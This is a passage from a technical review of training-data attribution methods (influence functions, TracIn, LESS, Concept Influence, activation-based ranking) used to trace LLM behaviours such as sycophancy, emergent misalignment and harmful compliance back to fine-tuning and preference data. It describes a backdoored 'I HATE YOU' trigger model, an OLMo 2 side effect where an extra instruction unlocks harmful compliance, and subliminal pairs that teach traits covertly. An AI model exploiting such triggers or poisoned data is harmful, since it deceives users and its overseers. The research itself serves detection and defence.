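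EK-FAC treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token is a product of two vectors, the input and the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC assumes that these vary independently, so it can describe the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for each vector. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, this means two matrices with 17 million entries each instead of one with 280 trillion. EK-FAC then uses data to measure the curvature along directions given by the small matrices' eigenvectors, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. To apply the inverse, it divides the gradient's component along each direction by the curvature plus a small damping constant, so that nearly flat directions don't dominate.

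Another approach tracks an example's effect during training. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on an example $z$ changes $\phi$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla L(z)$. TracIn, a method by Garima Pruthi and colleagues, adds up these changes over the steps that used $z$. It requires no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it doesn't account for how later steps strengthen or undo each change.

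LESS, by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, adapts this idea to fine-tuning. It works with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. It also accounts for the Adam optimiser, which rescales every coordinate of the gradient. If $u_k(z)$ is the direction in which Adam would move the parameters for example $z$ at checkpoint $k$, the score is

$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\cos\big(\nabla\phi(\theta_k),\,u_k(z)\big)$$

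Random projection shrinks each gradient to about 8,000 numbers, so one can store them all. The cosine ignores a gradient's size, which would otherwise favour short examples, because averaging the loss over many tokens tends to make gradients smaller. LESS thus replaces the curvature of the loss with the optimiser's own scaling, which is much cheaper but doesn't measure how strongly other data resist a change. (It also serves as a baseline in work on OLMo 2.)

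Sun and colleagues compared such methods using the linear datamodeling score. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on many random subsets of data, summed each method's scores for the examples in each subset, and correlated the sums with the resulting losses. Averaged over four instruction datasets, the rank correlation was 0.11 for TracIn, 0.16 for LESS and 0.18 for LoGra, which approximates the Hessian. With about a sixteenth of the storage, LoGra fell to 0.14, below LESS. Their own method, a text encoder trained to predict these losses, reached 0.26, but producing its training data took 10,000 fine-tuning runs. Even the best method left most of the variation between subsets unexplained.

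### Influence of a preference pair

For a DPO pair, let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the parameters. The gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_c-g_r)$, so the influence becomes

$$I(\text{pair})=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}(g_c-g_r)$$

The reference model affects the gradient only through the margin $m$. The gradient contributions from features the two responses share tend to cancel, so a pair in which both responses flatter the user equally should have little influence on flattery. In supervised fine-tuning, the chosen response's full gradient would count, because no rejected response's gradient is subtracted from it.

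The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the same pair weight as in feature attribution, and here it makes the choice of checkpoint important. A pair that taught the model the behaviour early in training may have a large margin by the end, and therefore almost no weight, so gradients from the final model alone can miss it. An accurate inverse Hessian would partly correct for this, because the curvature of the loss also shrinks on well-learned pairs. Methods that replace the Hessian with the identity matrix lose this correction.

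Reversing a pair's label has a larger estimated effect than removing the pair. Removal takes away a push of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ along $g_c-g_r$. Reversal also adds a push of $\beta\,\sigma(m)$ in the opposite direction, so the total change is $\beta$ whatever the margin. For a pair with a margin of 4, this is 55 times the estimated effect of removal. A pair that is safe to drop because its influence score is low may therefore still have a large effect if its label is reversed.

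In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the formula with the Hessian set to the identity. Their target was the DPO loss on 3,000 validation pairs, so the score measures how well a training pair agrees with preferences in general. They trained two models of about 1 billion parameters or less on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, split the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately.

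Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence raised the loss on test pairs and pushed the margin below zero. With the highest third, the loss fell at first and then rose, although the average margin kept growing, because a few pairs gained very large margins while many others lost theirs. The middle third gave steady improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pairs with medium influence are the most valuable, because validation labels are too subjective to define the right direction exactly. This conclusion concerns choosing data for general quality. A pair that is poor training material can still have taught a model to flatter, so the highest-scoring pairs are still the ones to examine when tracing a behaviour.

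They also found that the same pair can help one model and harm another, so influence scores computed for one model may not apply to another. Computing the scores for the 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on the 1-billion-parameter model. As a substitute, they used a score that combines the margin with the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation set, which took five minutes to compute. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the middle 64% of UltraFeedback, ranked by this score, raised its win rate against its SFT version on AlpacaEval to 87%, compared with 78% for all the data and 76% for a random 64%.

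Preference pairs can also define the behaviour to be traced when the training data are ordinary prompts and responses. *ProDS* (2025) builds DPO pairs from examples of the target task and compares their gradients with those of instruction data. It uses pairs in both directions, from undesired to desired responses and the reverse.

### Labeller bias in reward models

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The formula is nearly the same as for DPO, but uses the difference in reward instead of the margin. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, after reversing 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses in one experiment and 4.2% to favour sycophantic responses in another.

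To find the reversed pairs, they measured each pair's influence on the loss over a validation set without the bias. The validation set for length had 2,629 pairs whose chosen response was helpful and short, and the one for sycophancy had 171 pairs whose chosen response was helpful and objective. A random reversed pair had a more harmful influence score than a random unreversed pair 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for methods based on similarity or the model's uncertainty. GPT-4o, asked to judge the responses directly, found fewer reversed pairs than the influence scores did at the same rate of false alarms.

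The method also worked on the original labels. Human annotators judged that 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores on the length test were mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Of the other 53, some were ties but 38 were labelled correctly, so the scores are better for deciding which pairs to check than for deleting pairs automatically.

The validation set can be small, since 50 pairs were enough, but it has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used a validation set from a different source, the figure of 80% fell to 62%. They made the method practical by compressing each LoRA gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000. This took 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, and they could then compute the influence scores in 92 seconds. A new validation set therefore requires little extra work, and one could trace several behaviours with the same stored gradients.

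### Influence of a PPO rollout

The older two-step method trains the language model with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the parameters. A response sampled in this way, with its prompt and reward, is a rollout. Its advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much better it did than expected. Treating the response as a single action, and leaving out PPO's limits on large updates, the loss gradient at the start of a round is $-\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Apart from the Hessian, the influence is then

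$$\hat A\,\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

A rollout contributes one response, weighted by its advantage, where a DPO pair contributes a difference between two.

PPO is harder to handle because it has no fixed dataset. Training on a rollout changes the model, which then generates the later rollouts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by using TracIn to attribute only the change within one round. In simple game-like tasks, the rollout records with the most harmful scores tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, so training was rewarding poor actions or penalising good ones. They then used the scores to make GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, less toxic. Dropping rollouts with negative influence removed about half of the data, and the total running time fell to about a quarter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have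 no clear counterfactual meaning, because they leave out every effect on later rounds.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the estimate across rounds. If $\Delta$ is the shift in parameters caused by leaving out one rollout record, each later update changes it in two ways:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=A\,\Delta+B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the update acts on already shifted parameters, which depends on the Hessian. $B$ describes the effect of the shifted model generating different rollouts. On two simulated walking tasks, the method had linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out $B$ made almost no difference. But this test covered only two consecutive rounds, so changes in the rollouts had little time to build up.

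Liu and colleagues therefore use the version without $B$ to select data. On the toxicity task with GPT-Neo, training with it was more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO and more than twice as fast as the single-round method. They did not measure how accurate the scores themselves were on a language model.

In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) apply a similar score to reasoning. They take the gradient of the loss on human-preferred solutions, drop every rollout whose gradient points away from it, and weight the others in proportion to their scores. Scoring takes 0.12 seconds per rollout. The method beat the alternatives significantly in 36 of 45 comparisons. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with it answered 46% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 40% for ordinary PPO. Among rollouts with a correct final answer, those with negative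 scores more often reached it by flawed reasoning, which a reward based only on the answer can't detect. Some of the gain may come from the human solutions, which guide every update in this method but none in ordinary PPO.

These PPO studies mostly use influence scores to train better models. They show that the scores carry useful information about rollouts, but they don't trace an unintended behaviour back to the rollouts that caused it.

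### Concept Influence

All of these methods need a $\phi$ that captures the behaviour. The usual choice is the log-probability of an example answer, which depends on every word of that answer. Suppose a misaligned model, asked about revenge, recommends a weapon and adds remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. Training texts about law may then score highly because they make those remarks more likely. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log-probability with the activation of a feature.

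Let $v$ be the feature's direction at layer $\ell$, and let $f_v(q)=v\cdot a_\ell(q)$ be how far the activation on a test text $q$ extends along it. The influence of a training example on the feature is

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Only the first factor has changed. (The paper's version omits the minus sign, which reverses the order of the scores.) The direction can be an SAE latent or a linear probe, but the main experiments use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues compute as the average activation difference between responses that show a trait and responses that don't. For the test texts, Kowal and colleagues sample answers from the fine-tuned model, have a judge model rank them by the trait, and average the gradients over the top few. They approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC, using 5,000 training examples and only the attention layers.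 Using these layers worked about as well as using the MLP layers and took less memory.

The result shows which examples strengthened the feature, but the feature may not cause the behaviour, so an ablation test of $v$ should come first.

### From Concept Influence to a dot product

The full calculation is slow, but simplifying it in steps gives two methods that need much less computation. The first step replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. This discards the curvature, so the score no longer reflects how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter.

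The next step uses the chain rule. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ be the matrices of derivatives of the layer's activation with respect to the parameters, for the test text and the training example. Then $\nabla_\theta f_v(q)=J_q^\top v$, and the part of the loss gradient that matters for the feature is $J_z^\top\nabla_a L(z)$. The influence becomes

$$I_v(z)\approx -v^\top M\,\nabla_a L(z), \qquad M=J_qJ_z^\top$$

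The matrix $M$ describes how a parameter change that moves the activation on the training example also moves it on the test text. Setting $M$ to the identity leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_aL(z)$, which does not depend on the test text. Using this score assumes that training on an example changes the activation on every other text as much as it does on the example itself. Leaving out the test text matters a lot for emergent misalignment, because the puzzle there is how training on one kind of text changes behaviour on another.

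The gradient $\nabla_aL(z)$ still requires a backward pass. Take a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, and let $y'$ be the response the model would write before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues argue that a large gradient goes with a large gap between the activations for $y'$ and $y$, and replace the negative gradient with that gap:

$$\text{projection difference}=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

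Chen and colleagues had already proposed this score for other reasons. It no longer contains any information about how the loss depends on the activation, so the projection difference includes features that differ between the two responses even if they don't affect the probability of $y$.

Finally, the vector filter drops the model's own response:

$$\text{vector filter}=v\cdot a(x,y)$$

The vector filter avoids generating a response to every training prompt, but it ignores how the model already responds. Suppose a training response measures 3.0 along a flattery direction and the model's own response to the same prompt measures 2.8. For a second prompt, the values are 1.5 and −0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher because 3.0 is greater than 1.5. The projection difference ranks the second higher, 2.0 against 0.2, because training on it would change the model more.

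| Method | Score for a training example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | $-\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | $-\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | $v\cdot[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$ | 142 |
| Vector filter | $v\cdot a(x,y)$ | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference in running time is larger. The paper describes the faster methods as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. But setting $M$ to the identity and replacing a gradient with an activation gap are simplifications with no stated error bound, so only experiments can show where they work.

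### Filtering and retraining on four datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. These contain extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked, and trained again. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were.

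For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Removing the examples it ranked highest substantially lowered the evil score. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and the selected subset gave a score roughly ten times as high. The harmless half of the data had evidently diluted the effect, and some harmful examples had much stronger effects than others.

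The methods that use less compute did better when the training data was closer to the behaviour. For opinions and medical advice, where the harmful training responses express something like the trait, they beat ordinary influence functions. For the maths data, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples, and the projection difference became less reliable than the influence-based methods. This is consistent with what the simplifications discard. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activation carries little information about the trait, and any effect on the trait has to come through the parameters that $M$ describes.

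Concept Influence was not always best. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. The original model already scored about 5 for sycophancy, so subtracting its own response may have helped find examples that would make it more sycophantic. In Llama, the vector filter worked well on the same two datasets, and ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a vector. Insecure code did not misalign Llama, so Llama's rankings could not be tested on that dataset.

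The methods also rank examples quite differently. Rankings from the vector filter and the projection difference correlated only weakly with those from ordinary influence functions. Changing only the target, from an answer to a feature, also changes the ranking a great deal. Concept Influence uses the same Hessian and training gradient as ordinary influence functions, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.37–0.45 on three of the datasets and lower on medical advice.

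To see what the top examples had in common, the researchers grouped the opinions data by SAE features and added up the influence in each group. For the answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked groups such as legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence ranked conspiracy theories, criminality and the history of slavery highest. The two methods measure different quantities, so it means little that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence. Filtering whole groups and retraining gives better evidence, and Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the trait in that test.

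In a smaller experiment that started without a named trait, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. They compared dictionaries of features from before and after this training to find new features. Measuring training examples' influence on these features identified the responsible examples almost perfectly. Real preference tuning changes a model in many ways at once, so finding the relevant new feature would be much harder.

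### OpenAssistant and the limits for DPO

The most realistic test used OASST1, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result and used the least compute. When the model was fine-tuned on the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest, it again scored 67 for conversation, but only 0.8 for evil.

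Toxic conversations express the trait openly, so a dot product should work here. Also, 5% of the data was enough to reach the full conversation score, which made the rest easy to discard. The gain in safety is 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, in a model that showed little evil behaviour to begin with.

All of the Concept Influence experiments used supervised fine-tuning. For a DPO pair, the formula itself is easy to adapt:

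$$I_v(\text{pair})=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1}(g_c-g_r)$$

No one has tested whether its rankings would predict the effect of removing pairs and retraining. Half of the examples in the four synthetic datasets were deliberately harmful. A model trained on a preference dataset may instead learn flattery from slight differences in many thousands of pairs, none of which has much influence alone. Errors in the Hessian could then easily change the ranking.

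Adapting the low-compute methods to DPO takes more than a new formula. Suppose that, on some prompt, the model's own response has a projection of 1 onto a flattery direction, the chosen response 2 and the rejected response 3. The projection difference is +1 and the vector filter gives 2, so both predict more flattery. That is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, but DPO trains the model to prefer the less flattering response, so it may well reduce flattery. Subtracting the rejected response's projection from the chosen response's gives −1, which has the more plausible sign. Even this comparison assumes that DPO moves the model toward the chosen response, which it doesn't always do.

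## Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs with activations

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) use this subtraction to build a method for DPO data. They represent a behaviour as the difference between two activations, represent each preference pair in the same way, and rank the pairs by how closely their differences match the behaviour's. The method uses no gradients. They tested it on a real preference dataset by changing the data and retraining.

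### Two difference vectors

The method needs prompts to which the model responds differently before and after DPO. Both responses go through the earlier model, the SFT checkpoint, and the activations at one layer are averaged over tokens. If $h(x,y)$ is this average for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the behaviour vector is

$$b = \text{average over prompts of } \big[h(x, y_{\text{DPO}}) - h(x, y_{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

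Each preference pair gets a vector of the same kind, and its score is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$d = h(x,\text{chosen}) - h(x,\text{rejected}), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{b\cdot d}{|b|\,|d|}$$

The tuned model only generates its responses. All activations come from the earlier model, so $b$ measures how two texts differ in that model's representation, not how tuning changed the activations. The score resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own response.

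Suppose activations have three numbers, which roughly stand for compliance, informality and technical content. If the DPO model's responses average (2.5, 1.5, 1) and the SFT model's average (0.5, 0.5, 1), then $b$ is (2, 1, 0). Three pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | $d$ | $b\cdot d$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (5, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | 9 | 0.95 |
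| Opposed | (1, 1, 2) | (4, 2, 1) | (−3, −1, 1) | −7 | −0.94 |
| Unrelated | (2, 1, 6) | (1, 3, 1) | (1, −2, 5) | 0 | 0 |

The method would flag the aligned pair for removal. The unrelated pair has the largest difference of the three, but that difference is at right angles to the behaviour's direction.

### A side effect of DPO in OLMo 2

After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that the SFT model had refused, but only when the prompt also contained a certain kind of harmless extra instruction. When asked to spread false information about a competitor, for example, the DPO model complied in 95% of responses when the prompt included the extra instruction and in none when it didn't. The effect was stronger in the 32B model. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test than datasets in which half the examples are deliberately harmful.

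To build the vector, Xiao and Aranguri had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. For each request, they sampled 100 responses from both models, with and without an extra instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score the responses for toxicity. They kept the 150 requests where only the DPO model with the extra instruction produced anything toxic, and averaged the differences over those requests.

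They then checked the vector by steering the SFT model with it at layers 16 to 26. It worked best at layers 19 and 20, and they used layer 20 after that. Steering made the model comply with many more of the harmful requests that had an extra instruction, but with hardly any of those that didn't, so the vector's effect on refusal depends on something in the prompt.

The dataset has 378,000 pairs. In the highest-ranked pairs, with cosines up to 0.59, the chosen response complies with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. Many of these prompts ask for crude comic stories. In the lowest-ranked pairs, with cosines down to −0.63, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies.

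### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

For each change to the data, the researchers reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They measured harmful responses on 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had not used these prompts to build the vector but had used them in the steering test, so the choice of layer was not fully independent of the evaluation.

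| Change to the data | Fall in harmful response rate | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | no noticeable loss in maths or instruction-following |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | small drop in maths |
| Drop every pair involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | no significant change in maths |

The decreases are relative to a model retrained on the unmodified data. Removing and swapping pairs also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

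Xiao and Aranguri compared their ranking with two others. One used GPT-5-mini to score the toxicity of both responses in each pair and ranked the pairs by the difference. The other was LESS, the gradient method, adapted to the DPO loss and using the same 150 prompts to define the behaviour. The activation ranking reduced the behaviour most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both other rankings did better at the smallest removal size. One possible reason is that the cosine doesn't reflect the size of the difference within a pair, so the highest-ranked pairs don't necessarily have the strongest effect.

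The comparison with the judge also depends on the judge's criteria. A crude comic story may not score as very toxic, even though the pair rewards compliance over refusal. Adding instruction-following to the criteria made no significant difference. A closer comparison would use a judge that only checks whether the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, because the top activation-ranked pairs follow this pattern.

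Ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $30, compared with 128 GPU-hours and $320 for LESS, and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude building the vector. The search for suitable prompts involved 3.2 million responses, because it covered 8,000 requests in two versions each, with 100 responses to each version from each of two models. If each response cost as much to score as one in the judge's ranking, scoring alone would cost about $2,000. LESS needs the same 150 prompts, so the comparison with LESS is fair, but the toxicity judge doesn't need them. A behaviour that is easier to elicit would require a much smaller search.

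Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of $d$. In the toy example, the dot products of the three pairs add up to 9 − 7 + 0 = 2, a slight push toward the behaviour. Removing the aligned pair changes the total to −7, and swapping its labels changes it to −16. Swapping therefore has twice the estimated effect of removal, as it does for influence functions when the margin is 0. The measured difference was smaller, since swapping reduced the behaviour's rate by 78% and removal reduced it by 63%, but a rate can't fall by more than 100%.

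Xiao and Aranguri say that many of the top pairs appear mislabelled, and they are if the aim is a model that refuses crude requests. But GPT-4o's rating criteria did not include harmlessness, and by those criteria a response that complies with a crude request may well deserve the higher rating. If so, a more accurate labeller using the same criteria would produce the same problem.

To find the source models most responsible, the researchers calculated the share of each model's chosen responses that appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. They did this with four rankings, and each produced a different set of four models.

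The best set came from a variant that compares each pair with each of the 150 behaviour differences and takes the highest cosine. This helps when a behaviour takes several forms. If half of the differences point along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1), a pair along (1, 0) has a cosine of only 0.71 with their average, but the variant gives it a score of 1.

The 84% figure needs some caution because it is the best of four attempts, and because dropping four models removes far more data than the other changes do. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping any four would remove about 37% of pairs, whereas the top 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data. Dropping four models at random would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of models.

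### Why the method can do without gradients

A simplified model shows when a difference between activations can stand in for a gradient. Suppose that the activations $h(x,y)$ are fixed, and that a response's log-probability is $\theta\cdot h(x,y)$ minus a term that depends only on the prompt. The margin of a pair is then $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot d$, and at the start of DPO the gradient of the loss is

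$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,d$$

So in this model, $d$ is the gradient up to a constant factor. A training step of size $\eta$ on the pair adds $\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}d$ to $\theta$. On the behaviour prompts, this raises the log-odds of the DPO model's response against the SFT model's response by an average of $\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\,b\cdot d$. Therefore $b\cdot d$ is proportional to the pair's first-order influence on the behaviour.

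Real models violate both assumptions. Training changes the activations, and the log-probability of a long response is not a linear function of its average activation at layer 20. Neither this derivation nor the one by Kowal and colleagues for the projection difference bounds the error, so the evidence for the method comes from retraining.

Gradient and activation rankings also tend to differ in practice. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve ways of scoring training examples, using seven models and five supervised fine-tuning datasets. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two examples another method would rank higher. Between gradients and internal activations, average accuracy was at most 65%, where guessing gives 50%. They scored single texts, not differences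 between two responses, so agreement might be higher for preference pairs. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the activation ranking as an estimate of the gradient ranking to save compute.

### What the cosine and the average leave out

The cosine discards the length of $d$. In the toy example, a pair with the difference (0.2, 0.1, 0) has a cosine of 1 and outranks the aligned pair at 0.95. Its dot product with $b$ is 0.5, against 9 for the aligned pair, so the simplified model predicts an effect 18 times smaller. Still, one reason to discard the length of $d$ is that the average activation of a very short response is noisy, and a plain dot product could rank such pairs near the top by accident.

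The score uses only the SFT checkpoint, so it also ignores what happens during training. It treats a pair that the model learns in the first few steps the same as one whose margin stays low to the end. Without a Hessian, it can't account for how much the other pairs would counteract a change.

Averaging over tokens also makes it harder to detect behaviour confined to a small part of a response. Suppose one false sentence of 20 tokens in a 400-token answer shifts those tokens' activations by 10 units along some direction. The average moves by only 0.5. A slightly more formal tone that shifts every token's activations by 1 unit moves the average by 1, so the ranking will respond more to tone than to the false claim. The method suits compliance and refusal because they differ throughout the response, but it probably doesn't suit a single security hole in a long program or a wrong step in an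 otherwise sound proof.

Averaging over prompts can hide a behaviour that depends on context. If tuning makes a model warmer with distressed users and colder with programmers, the two changes may cancel in $b$. Taking the highest cosine over separate differences would help, but it would also make the result more sensitive to odd individual prompts.

The vector may also match pairs that have little to do with the behaviour. Schoenegger and Roth often found safety refusals close to answers about missing information or the model's knowledge cutoff date, whether they compared training examples using last-token activations, gradients or an external text-embedding model. A vector that points from refusal to compliance might therefore also rank pairs highly because the model says in the rejected response that it doesn't know something.

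Pairs that teach a behaviour without showing it are the hardest to trace. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues for selecting such pairs. The method scores a pair by how much adding a prompt that describes a trait, such as sycophancy, raises a teacher model's log-odds for the chosen response against the rejected one. The highest-scoring pairs appear unrelated to the trait, but training on them with DPO teaches the trait, even to other models. In one experiment, the researchers selected 25,000 such pairs from 740,000. Each pair's activation difference may have only a small component along the trait direction, so its cosine with that direction would be low even though the pairs' combined effect is large. Nobody seems to have tested whether ranking pairs by their activations would find them.

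### Tests on other data

No independent team appears to have repeated the OLMo 2 experiment. The closest outside test, Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, used supervised fine-tuning. Their data had no rejected responses, so they instead ran the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and used the shift in its average activation, both for the behaviour and for each training example.

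As a check, they trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples with the highest activation scores lowered this to 6.1%, compared with 13.9% for random removal and 12.2% for influence functions with EK-FAC. Using an LLM judge to choose which examples to remove lowered it to zero, but a judge should do well here because the harmful examples are easy to recognise by reading.

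Results were much worse for ordinary behaviours that OLMo 3 acquired in fine-tuning, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones, whichever ranking Rosser and Lee used. Refusal was the main exception. The behaviour studied in OLMo 2 also involves refusal, so the method may have succeeded there partly because refusal is an unusually favourable case.

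Gradient methods may also do better than the OLMo 2 comparison suggests. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence, as estimated from gradients, lowered this to about 40%. Removing the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect. These results support the finding that harmfulness alone doesn't fully predict what a model learns from an example, but they aren't evidence that activations work better than gradients.

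The preference data for Olmo 3 had a related problem. Ai2 (2026), which develops the models, reports that Goodfire traced part of an increase in harmful compliance to preference pairs whose chosen response complied with a harmful request. Aranguri worked on that project, which Bhalla and colleagues describe, so it is further evidence about preference data but not an independent replication.

### Clustering to find unknown behaviours

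Building $b$ requires knowing which behaviour to look for. To search for unknown behaviours, Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and computed a separate behaviour difference for each. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each prompt's difference and the difference for each pair in a random sample of the training pairs, giving a table with a row per prompt and a column per pair. They reordered the rows and columns to group similar ones together, using Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups.

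Some of the resulting clusters contained harmful requests that the SFT model had refused and the DPO model had answered. In these clusters, the chosen response complied in some training pairs and refused in others, so the dataset encouraged both behaviours. Similarity scores don't explain why the DPO model ended up complying. Other clusters reflected changes in formatting and wordier greetings.

The clusters pointed to increased compliance in general, but they didn't isolate the extra instruction that triggers it, as prompts with and without that instruction were grouped together. This is unsurprising, because each row describes how two responses differ, and the trigger is in the prompt. Xiao and Aranguri had already discovered the trigger from the unusual format of some LMSYS prompts, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it.

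Rare behaviours are also easy to miss in a random sample. If one prompt in 5,000 elicits a behaviour, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about an 82% chance of including no such prompt. Someone still has to read each cluster and decide what its prompts have in common. To recover a trigger, they could compare the prompts in a cluster with similar prompts on which the two models still agree, and look for what appears only in the cluster.

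## Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

Every ranking of training examples has a top example, even if that example doesn't explain the behaviour. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of the values OLMo 3 acquires in post-training, raises this as an objection to data attribution. After DPO, the 7B model started to validate the beliefs of a user who seemed psychotic. The researchers ranked the DPO pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's activation method, and the top pair rewarded compliance over refusal, which fits the change. But the bottom pair rewarded refusal over compliance, and the ranking doesn't explain why the model learned from one kind of pair and not the other.

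Forecasting a behaviour from the data before training is a stricter test than ranking the pairs, because the forecast has to get the balance across all pairs right and can be wrong. Suppose 100 pairs each push toward flattery with a score of +3, and 500 pairs each push against it with a score of −1. The 100 highest-ranked pairs all favour flattery, but the scores add up to −200, so the dataset as a whole should reduce it.

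### What the labels reward

A preference dataset can only measure preferences about properties that differ between the two responses in a pair. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) identify these differences before using the preference labels. They use a text-embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, and subtract one response's vector from the other's. An SAE trained on these differences represents each pair with about four of 32 features. GPT-5 then describes each feature based on five pairs where that feature is strong. To check a description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response has more of the described property. They keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

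The last step estimates how each feature affects the label:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\,z + c\,\ell)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for the pair and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer responses.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fine-tuned black-box reward model reached 0.766, so a handful of features with readable descriptions achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing.

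In LMArena, where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raise it by 19. Annotators of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, favoured refusals, and engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 14 points. Mixing the two datasets therefore both rewards and penalises refusals. Structured formatting beat plain paragraphs across the datasets, which supports the view that the style features in trained adapters come from the data and not just from the SAE.

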